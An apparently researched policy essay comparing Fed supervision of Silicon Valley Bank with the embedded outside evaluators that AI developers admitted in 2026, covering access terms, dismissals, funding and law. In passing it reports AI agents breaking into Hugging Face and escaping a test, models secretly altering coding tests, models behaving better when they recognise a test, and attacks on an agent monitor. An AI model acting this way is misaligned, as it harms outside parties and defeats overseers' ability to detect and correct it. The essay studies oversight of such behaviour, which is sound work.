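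Staff told the reviewers that pressure from above had made this worse. Under the previous vice chair, they felt they were expected to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them. In 2021 they dropped a planned memorandum of understanding about SVB's information technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. The reviewers also blamed looser rules. Under the liquidity requirements that applied before 2019, SVB would have held about 9% less in liquid assets than required in December 2022.

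This account is plausible but may be too kind to Barr. No written policy had told staff to be lenient with banks, and the reviewers conceded that the effect of the culture change was hard to judge. Barr took office in July 2022, so much of the slow work on the last memorandum happened while he was in charge. Tarullo points out that weak supervision of the three large banks that failed in 2023 continued under appointees of both parties.

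Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, has a different explanation. She believes that examiners pay too much attention to processes and documentation and too little to the risks that can sink a bank. There is some good evidence for this in the SVB case. In 2022 the team considered a full examination of interest-rate risk but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first. Tarullo notes that even on liquidity, supervisors concentrated on how SVB managed the risk and largely overlooked how little liquidity it had.

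But SVB's supervisors made the opposite mistake from the one Bowman describes, by giving too much weight to the bank's current finances. They kept its management rating at satisfactory for years despite poor risk management, because the bank was making money and its weaknesses had not yet led to losses. Process and financial risk are also hard to separate. A missing backtest is a fault of process, but at SVB a backtest might have exposed the financial risk in time to reduce it.

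The two explanations are compatible, since a team can spend its time on the wrong questions and also hesitate to act on what it finds. Tarullo argues that both problems arise from how supervision works. Senior officials cannot easily tell whether an examiner has judged a bank's risks well, so they try to direct the work with set procedures. These can burden banks with unnecessary demands and discourage examiners from using their judgement, even as they miss serious dangers.

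Tarullo also thinks political pressure favours leniency. A bank that feels mistreated can complain to senior officials or a member of Congress, but outsiders rarely know when examiners have been too soft. In normal times, most voters and businesses want more lending. When regulators proposed guidance in 2006 on the risks of commercial property loans, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next few years, many with large losses on such loans.

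For these reasons, Tarullo thinks supervision will keep failing from time to time, even under officials who want it to be tough. He is cautious about the SVB case, because investigators who know that a bank failed will judge earlier decisions more harshly. He finds the usual theory of regulatory capture less convincing, since a bank may prefer to hire a rigorous examiner over a compliant one. The Fed's reviewers found no evidence of unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors.

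### What the Fed changed

Bowman's view became policy when Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told staff to put material financial risks ahead of processes, procedures and documentation. The memo was dated 29 October 2025, and the Fed published it the following month. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a longer version, replaced it in April 2026. Under the new version, examiners may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) on safety grounds only if the fault has done significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" unless the bank corrects it in time. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", with "abnormal" meaning substantially higher than normal or significant.

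The test is similar to the one in the rule the OCC and FDIC adopted in August 2026, and its supporters can argue that it would have helped at SVB. One way to show significant harm is to estimate that a bank would no longer be well capitalised if its assets were valued at current prices. SVB would clearly have met that condition by September 2022. An examiner working under the new principles might have spent less time on the audit department's methods and focused on the bonds. The principles also require an MRA to explain in plain language what is wrong and what would count as a satisfactory correction, which should make it harder for a bank to delay by claiming not to understand.

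The new standard would have been much less useful in 2020 or 2021, when interest rates were near zero and SVB's bonds had not yet lost much value. An examiner who noticed the missing backtests would have needed evidence of a plausible and significant risk of significant harm. The old team had settled for advice and observations, and the new principles make non-binding observations the normal response to faults that don't meet that test. Examiners should usually also limit themselves to an observation when a bank finds a serious fault itself and promptly starts to correct it in a reasonable way. SVB could have claimed this treatment in April 2022 for the weaknesses on its own list.

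The Fed has also made it easier for banks to close findings. When a bank's internal auditors confirm that a fault is fixed, examiners should normally review the auditors' work instead of repeating it. They should then close the finding without waiting to see whether the repair lasts, and issue a new one if it does not. This saves time for both sides, and banks have less reason to hurry if an order stays in force after the work is done. Citigroup's auditors rejected their own bank's evidence, which is the kind of check the Fed now wants to rely on. But SVB's auditors, who had found errors in its interest-rate models as early as December 2020, lacked the standing to get them corrected. Examiners can still do their own testing if they judge a bank's audit department ineffective, but the Fed did not reach that conclusion about SVB until May 2022.

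Horizontal reviews of large banks now need approval from the Fed's deputy director of supervision, who must decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. Banks had complained that these reviews turned the best practice at any one bank into a requirement for all the others, and Tarullo accepts that some limit was justified. But in early 2023, reviewers conducting a horizontal review of liquidity questioned SVB's assumption that customers would wait a month before leaving, and they were preparing to recommend an urgent finding when the bank failed.

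The Fed encourages banks to report examiners who do not follow the new principles. The principles include no similar channel for reporting examiners who are too lenient, which adds to the imbalance Tarullo describes.

In November 2025 the Fed also changed its ratings so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. Bowman had complained that about two-thirds of the largest institutions had unsatisfactory ratings, although most of them met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity. When most banks are rated unsatisfactory, the ratings do little to identify the dangerous ones. But in August 2022, less than seven months before SVB collapsed, the Fed gave the bank the highest rating for capital, a satisfactory rating for liquidity and a deficient one for governance. Under the new system, SVB would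 have counted as well managed.

The plan to cut supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026 applies to the Fed's Board in Washington, not to the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the Fed's examiners. The cut could speed up decisions if regional supervisors no longer have to persuade so many people at headquarters, as they felt they had to with SVB. It could also slow decisions down, because a smaller Board staff will still have to approve enforcement actions against banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

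## Outside evaluators inside AI developers in 2026

The Fed had powers over Silicon Valley Bank but was slow to use them. The outside evaluators who began working inside AI developers in 2026 have only the rights each company has granted them. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators on terms close to an employee's, but they have since offered very different access.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

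The nonprofit METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This included raw chains of thought, the text an AI model produces while working towards an answer. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

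The investigation at OpenAI that summer was harder because METR had to reconstruct how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research did the work. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). CNBC (2026) reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation.

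Three people on site for six days can put in at most 18 person-days of work. In 2014 a typical New York Fed team of about 21 people spent more time than that on its bank every day. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had little time to check it.

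The limits on access that Charnock and colleagues described made the work harder still. If the investigators suspected that one instruction in the test had led the agents to look for a way out, they couldn't rerun the test without that instruction to see whether the agents behaved differently, because they couldn't query the model. They could only look for signs in the records. And without direct access to the infrastructure data, they were less likely to notice that a record was missing.

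Even so, the investigation was worth doing. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. METR published its findings in late August, so the public learned more about this failure within weeks than it usually learns about a bank examination in years.

Longer, more narrowly focused visits have also produced results. In an exercise that METR lists as published in October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had in a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders can find faults in a developer's safeguards. They were closer to the Portuguese inspections of banks' loan books than to resident supervision, because the evaluators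 came to answer one question and then left.

### Apollo Research's case for earlier access

Apollo Research thinks testing only the final checkpoint is too late, and a hypothetical training run shows why. Halfway through, the developer notices that its AI model passes coding tests by secretly altering them. The developer adds a penalty for altering tests and continues training. By the final checkpoint, the model no longer alters any test that the developer checks.

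The model may have learned to write honest code, or it may have learned when cheating is likely to be noticed. An evaluator who has only the final checkpoint could get the same clean results in either case. If she also has the earlier checkpoints and a record of the penalty, she can check whether the cheating returns in situations the penalty did not cover. Apollo Research adds that some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave more safely during the test, which is another reason to want more than the model's answers.

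Apollo also argues that developers can keep their secrets if an outsider reviews sensitive details of a training run and publishes only a conclusion. This would make the developer's claims more credible without giving competitors the details. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. But it thinks that finding out whether a model schemes against its developer takes different skills from building one, and that an outside group can use those skills at several companies. The advantage is similar to that of a horizontal review, because a team that has studied three developers' training runs is better placed to see what is odd about a fourth, but it depends on several developers giving the same team access.

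These arguments support early access more strongly than access equivalent to an employee's. An evaluator with a clear question could ask for particular checkpoints and records, which the developer could supply without opening everything else. Wider access is most useful when the evaluator does not know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A bank examiner who sits near the traders can get the same help from them.

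### From pledges to agreements

Amodei and Altman made their pledges on 12 September, and Altman pledged "employee-like access". On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House, agreeing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC said it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to.

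The companies then had to negotiate these points with the evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible in later talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carried the Reuters story.

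Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident examiners at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

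METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concluded that they were useful but fell well short of Altman's pledge. The table shows both companies' arrangements.

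| Arrangement | Task and scale | Publication and main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto and only narrow redactions; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs permission to publish |
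| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests safeguards and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models work against their developer and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to and can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
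| METR at OpenAI | Looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce, a research lab, at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, at OpenAI | Monitors training runs and helps to correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

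METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. At OpenAI, none of the four organisations can read employees' Slack messages. None has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi noted, although this was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. But Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the logs and report it if it finds one. If it lacks the right logs, it has to ask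 OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell the public only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

If an engineer who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with him. A bank has no such control over whom its examiners question. Examiners also tend to put the same question to several people, which would work less well if the company had chosen those people.

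OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had not promised a pilot with selected staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week assessment as an initial exercise, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with about eight more weeks and broader access.

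Anthropic's wider access also gives evaluators more material to review, which is a problem for a small team. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," Jacob Krell, a security consultant, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He doubted that six people could audit a frontier AI developer and thought the comparison with bank examiners made the team look worse. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012 and overlooked the reports that mattered. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 of them.

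Some of the limits on METR at Anthropic follow from METR's private status. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a bank can give its supervisor a confidential letter from its lawyers and still withhold that letter from people who sue it. The statute does not cover a nonprofit evaluator, so Anthropic would risk losing that right if it showed METR such a letter. Security is another reason for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

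### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Balesni and Korbak connect their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety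 organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said the misconduct went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

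Both accounts involve contact with an outside organisation, but they differ on whether the researchers shared something they should not have, and on whether this was OpenAI's real motive for dismissing them. OpenAI has kept its evidence private, so outsiders cannot settle either question. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. If he is right, evaluators may learn less even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss all three researchers, because the remaining employees do not know exactly what led to the dismissals.

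Bank employees who talk to examiners have some legal protection. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1831j, an insured bank may not dismiss or punish an employee for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible violation of law or gross mismanagement. An employee who loses a job for this reason can sue for reinstatement and compensation. The statute also covers the agencies' own staff, but its protection is limited. When Carmen Segarra sued the New York Fed under it, the judge ruled that the supervisory letter she accused Goldman of disregarding was not a law or regulation.

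California has a narrower protection for AI developers' staff. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power to deal with it. METR and Apollo fall into none of these categories, so a safety researcher has clearer protection when reporting a danger to a government official than when telling an embedded evaluator.

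### Private evaluators and who pays them

Officials would fit more easily into laws of this kind, but Anton Leicht thinks private evaluators are the better choice for now. He gives four reasons. The US government has too few people with the right expertise, while evaluators already have some and can hire quickly. Several parts of the government are competing to control AI policy, and a team built inside one could become useless if another wins. Evaluators also know the developers' staff and culture, whereas Leicht imagines a Slack channel going quiet when a government expert joins. Finally, he considers it too intrusive for a government to place officials inside private companies, and compares this to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

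Leicht's argument about expertise is his strongest, at least in the short term. The OCC can take five years or more to qualify an examiner, and AI developers will not wait that long. His argument about familiarity is more awkward, because familiarity is also the usual worry about resident bank examiners. He accepts that evaluators may become too friendly with their hosts. He thinks the danger is greatest while developers can choose whether to let anyone in, and expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires their presence. He also concedes that the government would need some expertise to oversee the evaluators.

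Financial incentives make the problem worse. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies to invite them back. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this to bond ratings before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposed that companies and governments pay into a common fund.

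Anthropic agrees that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but for now it pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits from developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it probably has enough money to risk offending a developer, but it would still lose its main source of information if the developer stopped cooperating.

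Industry funding does not have to compromise an overseer. The OCC gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank has little influence over it because the bank cannot withhold its fee or hire a replacement for the OCC. Private reviewers paid by individual banks are a closer comparison for AI evaluators.

In the British version, the section 166 review, an outside expert called a "skilled person" examines the bank. The regulator sets the questions, approves or appoints the expert, and receives the report, while the bank pays. The Financial Conduct Authority used this power at Royal Bank of Scotland in 2014, after small businesses complained about the unit that handled struggling borrowers. Although the bank was paying, the consultancy Promontory found widespread inappropriate treatment of customers. The regulator published only summaries, but a parliamentary committee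 released the full report in 2018.

American agencies have more often ordered a bank to hire its own consultant, with worse results. In 2011 they ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire consultants to find borrowers harmed by wrongful foreclosures. The consultants earned about $2 billion. In January 2013 the agencies ended most of the reviews early and had the companies pay borrowers under a settlement instead.

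That failure was mainly about cost and design, but New York's financial regulator also found that consultants had given in to a bank. In 2013 it concluded that Deloitte, which was reviewing Standard Chartered's payments under an order from regulators, had dropped a recommendation from its report after the bank objected. Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed not to take on some consulting work in the state for a year. In 2015 the same regulator decided that Promontory had lacked independent judgement in some of its earlier work for Standard Chartered, which had hired the firm itself. Promontory paid $15 million to settle.

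Promontory was tough on a bank when a regulator appointed it but, in New York's view, too soft when a bank did. Two assignments by different staff are weak evidence, but they suggest that who the client is matters more than who pays. They also weaken Leicht's hope that a government mandate would make evaluators tougher. Deloitte changed its report even though it was working under a mandate. A law that required AI developers to admit evaluators but let each developer choose and instruct its own would resemble the American arrangement. Under the British arrangement, the government would choose the evaluators and decide what they ask, and they would report directly to the government.

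### The law on access to AI developers

No American law yet gives evaluators or officials the standing access to an AI developer that examiners have to a national bank. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ evaluators, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. These laws should help a developer or a government find a competent evaluator, but they do not require a developer to let one in. Newsom left the question of whether to require this to the group of experts due to report in November, and also asked them what should count as an adequate audit.

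A requirement would also have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, warned that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Evaluators may then find it harder to persuade companies to make deeper changes. Bank examiners have had the same trouble with validation reports that banks write mainly for them. But without a requirement, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to renew the arrangement.

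The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July, also relies on independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and helped draft the bill, wants the government to license these organisations. He fears that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue would otherwise start "rubber-stamping stuff". The federal government already reviews some AI models before release under an executive order of 2 June, but these reviews are also voluntary, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026).

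American officials have stronger powers after something goes wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of the industry, can demand documents and testimony. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. A lawsuit can reveal internal messages that no evaluator at OpenAI can read. But like the Senate's reconstruction of JPMorgan's trading loss, it comes after the event, and it may take years.

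The European Union has gone further. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. They are closer to a section 166 review than to resident supervision, because the Commission uses them to answer a specific question about compliance or serious risk. They apply to models on the European market, so they are less useful for a model that an American developer uses only internally.

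US bank regulators may already have limited authority to examine AI developers under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank pays another company to perform certain services, 12 U.S.C. § 1867(c) lets the bank's regulator examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The services include bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions, and regulators have long applied the act to technology suppliers. Fed examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia in 2019.

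The act would probably cover a developer whose AI model sorts loan applications for a bank. Examiners could ask how the developer protects the bank's data, what tests it runs before updating the model, and how it would keep the service running during a failure. They would have a much weaker claim to inspect the training of an unreleased model or the agents that write the developer's own code. A regulator could argue that a fault in training affects the service the bank receives, but that argument would weaken the further the inspection moved from that service. Many banks use AI models through a cloud company, and examiners could then reach the cloud company more directly than the developer.

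## Bank and AI developer compared, point by point

The Bank Service Company Act lets examiners reach AI developers only through the services those developers sell to banks. Wills proposes a law that would apply to developers directly. It would prohibit certain activities, such as training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

### The case for supervising AI developers

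Under Wills's proposal, officials would start by collecting regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more about anything that worried them, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. They would also learn what unreleased models could do and how the company was using them. At first they might do little beyond passing on safety practices that had worked at other companies. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

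Wills favors supervision mainly because so much about AI is uncertain. The technology changes quickly enough to make fixed rules obsolete, and he accepts that many of the most serious dangers are still speculative. Supervisors can learn about AI while imposing few burdens, then tighten their demands if evidence of danger grows. He thinks lawsuits would be a poor substitute where the possible harm is to society as a whole, as when AI helps someone build weapons.

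The same discretion could let officials act arbitrarily, go easy on companies they like or block useful products. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* therefore sets three conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of that discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal.

The bank cases are most relevant to whether supervision can achieve its goal. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the information and discretion that Wills wants supervisors to have, and still acted too late. But the thrifts that lost most of their examiners in 1983 took more risks and failed more often, so the record does not support doing without supervisors either.

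### Five conditions tested against the banks

Bennett asks why nuclear power and finance have dedicated, continuous supervision when most industries do not. He argues that such supervision is worth having where firms game fixed rules, are hard to understand and can become dangerous quickly. It is affordable where accidents are very damaging and there are few firms to watch. He thinks AI developers fit this description, although he is unsure whether they game fixed rules. He warns that politics may explain why these two industries got such supervision, so AI developers' resemblance to them does not prove that AI developers need it.

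**Gaming.** Banks game rules. German banks estimated a lower chance of default for the same company when the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold. Bennett proposes letting supervisors demand any information they consider relevant, because a firm cannot prepare for a question it does not expect. But JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both told their supervisors about the new assumptions or models that made a breach disappear, so the supervisors needed only to ask the obvious question. An AI developer is similarly tempted whenever a release depends on a test, because it can train the model to pass without making the model safer.

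**Complexity.** JPMorgan produced more reports than 65 examiners could read, which supports Bennett's view that a complex firm needs full-time attention. Silicon Valley Bank's problem was simpler, and Fed staff described it accurately weeks before the bank collapsed. A dedicated team could learn how an AI developer's organisation works, as examiners do at a bank. But years of familiarity would help much less with the AI model, which the developer's own staff do not fully understand.

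**Speed.** The run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days, while the Fed had spent months preparing an informal action. Continuous access gives supervisors earlier warning, but that doesn't help if they take months to decide what to do. Drawing on Basel III, the bank rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, Mehta (2026) suggests in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that some responses be decided in advance. If an AI model crossed a declared danger threshold in a test, tighter controls would apply at once. Such a rule would have suited the Fed's hesitant team, but it gives up some of the discretion that Wills values and would sometimes restrict a harmless model.

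**High stakes.** A hypothetical team of 60 people might cost $30 million a year. It would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $30 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. Many people would dispute Bennett's assumption that the stakes in AI are at least comparable to those in finance and nuclear power. But the reduction needed is so small that the case for the team depends less on the exact stakes than on whether the team would prevent anything at all.

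**Few firms.** Bennett counts 54 nuclear plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the Fed's fullest supervision, and three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. With so few firms, a regulator can afford a dedicated team for each. The small number also fits the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses.

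But any threshold leaves some firm just below it. Silicon Valley Bank stayed in the Fed's programme for smaller banks until it had bought many of the bonds that ruined it. AI developers can grow quickly too, and matching an older model's abilities gets cheaper over time. Bennett suggests lighter supervision for smaller developers if their number grows, which is roughly how the Fed treated Silicon Valley Bank.

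### Bank tools at an AI developer

If an AI developer used versions of one large model to write code, run experiments and watch its other agents for misbehaviour, a bank examiner would first ask for an inventory of those versions. It would list each version's purpose, the tools and networks it can reach, the restrictions on it, the person responsible for it and its latest tests. The idea of an inventory carries over from banks to AI developers almost unchanged, and it would be especially useful for models that the public never sees.

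The Federal Reserve's current guidance also recommends assessing a bank's models together, because several of them may rely on the same data or assumptions. At the imaginary developer, the monitoring model and the agents it watches share an origin and may share blind spots. Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% get past both. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns against assuming independence without evidence.

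Only part of bank model validation carries over to AI developers. Monitoring suits AI agents well because developers can log what the agents do, and comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes works for common faults. Assessing conceptual soundness is much harder. A validator can ask why a borrower's income should predict default, but nobody can read billions of weights and explain why they should produce honest code. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some bank models, comparison with other models or measures of interpretability may be more practical than assessing the theory, and evaluators of AI models are nearly always in that position.

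*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) goes further and calls the stages of bank model risk management ineffective for generative AI, partly because they assume a static model and stable data. That is too sweeping, since an inventory of models is useful even if the models change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) makes the narrower and more convincing point that traditional validation assumes a model behaves consistently between reviews, an assumption that a continuously retrained system violates by design.

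They give the example of a hedge fund whose trading model depends on a supplier's language model. If the supplier upgrades its model, the fund's results may shift without setting off any alarm, because no single part has broken. An AI developer could create the same problem for itself by updating the model behind its own agents. It could reduce the risk by repeating its tests after every important change instead of on fixed dates.

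Effective challenge depends more on people than on technology, so the principle applies directly to AI developers. Like a bank's validators, a developer's safety staff need enough standing to be effective, which for them means being able to stop a training run or delay a release. An evaluator could ask when they last did so and what happened to the people who objected. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to assess the answer.

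Horizontal reviews need firms that an overseer can compare. Mehta proposes a government coordinator who would notice patterns that no single company could see, such as one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) working at two or more developers. Bank supervisors could already compare banks through the loans they shared, but AI developers would first have to run a common set of tests. If all the developers trained their models in similar ways, similar results would be weak evidence that the models were safe. Mehta also concedes that banks spent decades building their reporting before supervisors could measure the links between banks.

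An overseer could learn more from logs at an AI developer than at a bank. A developer can record every command an agent gives and much of the text it produces while working, but a bank cannot record what a trader is thinking. The agent's text still needs to be read with caution. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper supported by Microsoft, warns that a model's explanation of a decision has no necessary connection with how the model reached it. A log showing that an agent deleted a file is therefore better evidence than the agent's stated reason for deleting it.

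Bennett would give supervisors logs and, where necessary, the weights, but he doubts they would want the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. But Apollo Research's argument for earlier access suggests that supervisors would sometimes need to know what the developer rewarded and penalised during training.

Staff can also hide things from an overseer. Financial firms forbid employees to discuss business on private messaging services, so that supervisors can later read their business messages. A law on AI developers could include the same rule, but Bennett notes that people can still talk privately in person.

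The European Union's requirement that companies report serious incidents gives officials much less information. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. The paper suggests that uncertainty about what the requirement covers may be part of the reason. An examiner who can read the logs does not have to wait for the company to decide what counts as an incident.

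### The banks' bargain and who suffers the harm

In return for accepting examiners, banks get a charter, which lets them operate as banks, and deposit insurance, which lets them borrow cheaply from the public. The insurance puts government money at risk, so a bank has little basis for objecting when officials ask to see its loans. AI developers have neither a charter nor insured funding, and they could challenge examination in court or move some of their work abroad.

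The best reply is that a licence can itself be the benefit. Nuclear operators accept resident inspectors because they cannot otherwise run a plant, and Wills's proposal works the same way. Congress could also protect supervised developers from some lawsuits, though this would remove another reason for them to be careful. But the bargain is a better explanation of why banks cooperate than of why anyone should inspect them. The harm a failure can do to outsiders is a better reason for inspection, and it applies to AI developers too.

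Bank guidance protects outsiders mostly by protecting the bank, because it counts only financial harm as model risk. When a lending model fails, the bank is usually the first to lose money, but the first victim of the Hugging Face break-in was not the developer. A developer that counted only its own losses would record no harm if its agent did $50 million of damage to other firms in an attack nobody could trace.

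A law could easily define harm more broadly, and the OCC's framework for banks' use of AI already covers the effect on customers. Changing the developer's motives would be harder. A bank's managers have a commercial reason to find an error that will cost the bank money, even if they sometimes have stronger reasons to ignore it. A developer has less reason to look for harm to strangers, so its internal critics may need more outside support than a bank's validators do.

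### Insurance, liability and limits in place of capital

A bank's capital covers losses from its models' errors and gives its owners a reason to be careful. AI has no agreed equivalent, but several existing tools could partly serve these purposes.

An insurer would compensate victims, and it might insist on inspecting a developer before selling it a policy. But insurers set prices mainly from past losses, and there is little history of serious accidents caused by AI. American Banker cites a report that found significant gaps in what standard policies cover. American nuclear operators have to buy private insurance and, after a very costly accident, contribute to a shared pool. Half a dozen AI developers could do something similar, although no pool they could fund would cover the worst disasters people fear.

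Legal liability can make a developer pay for harm to others, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million, because they cannot lose more than the company. Even if the courts worked perfectly, the owners would have only a tenth of the incentive they should have to prevent the damage.

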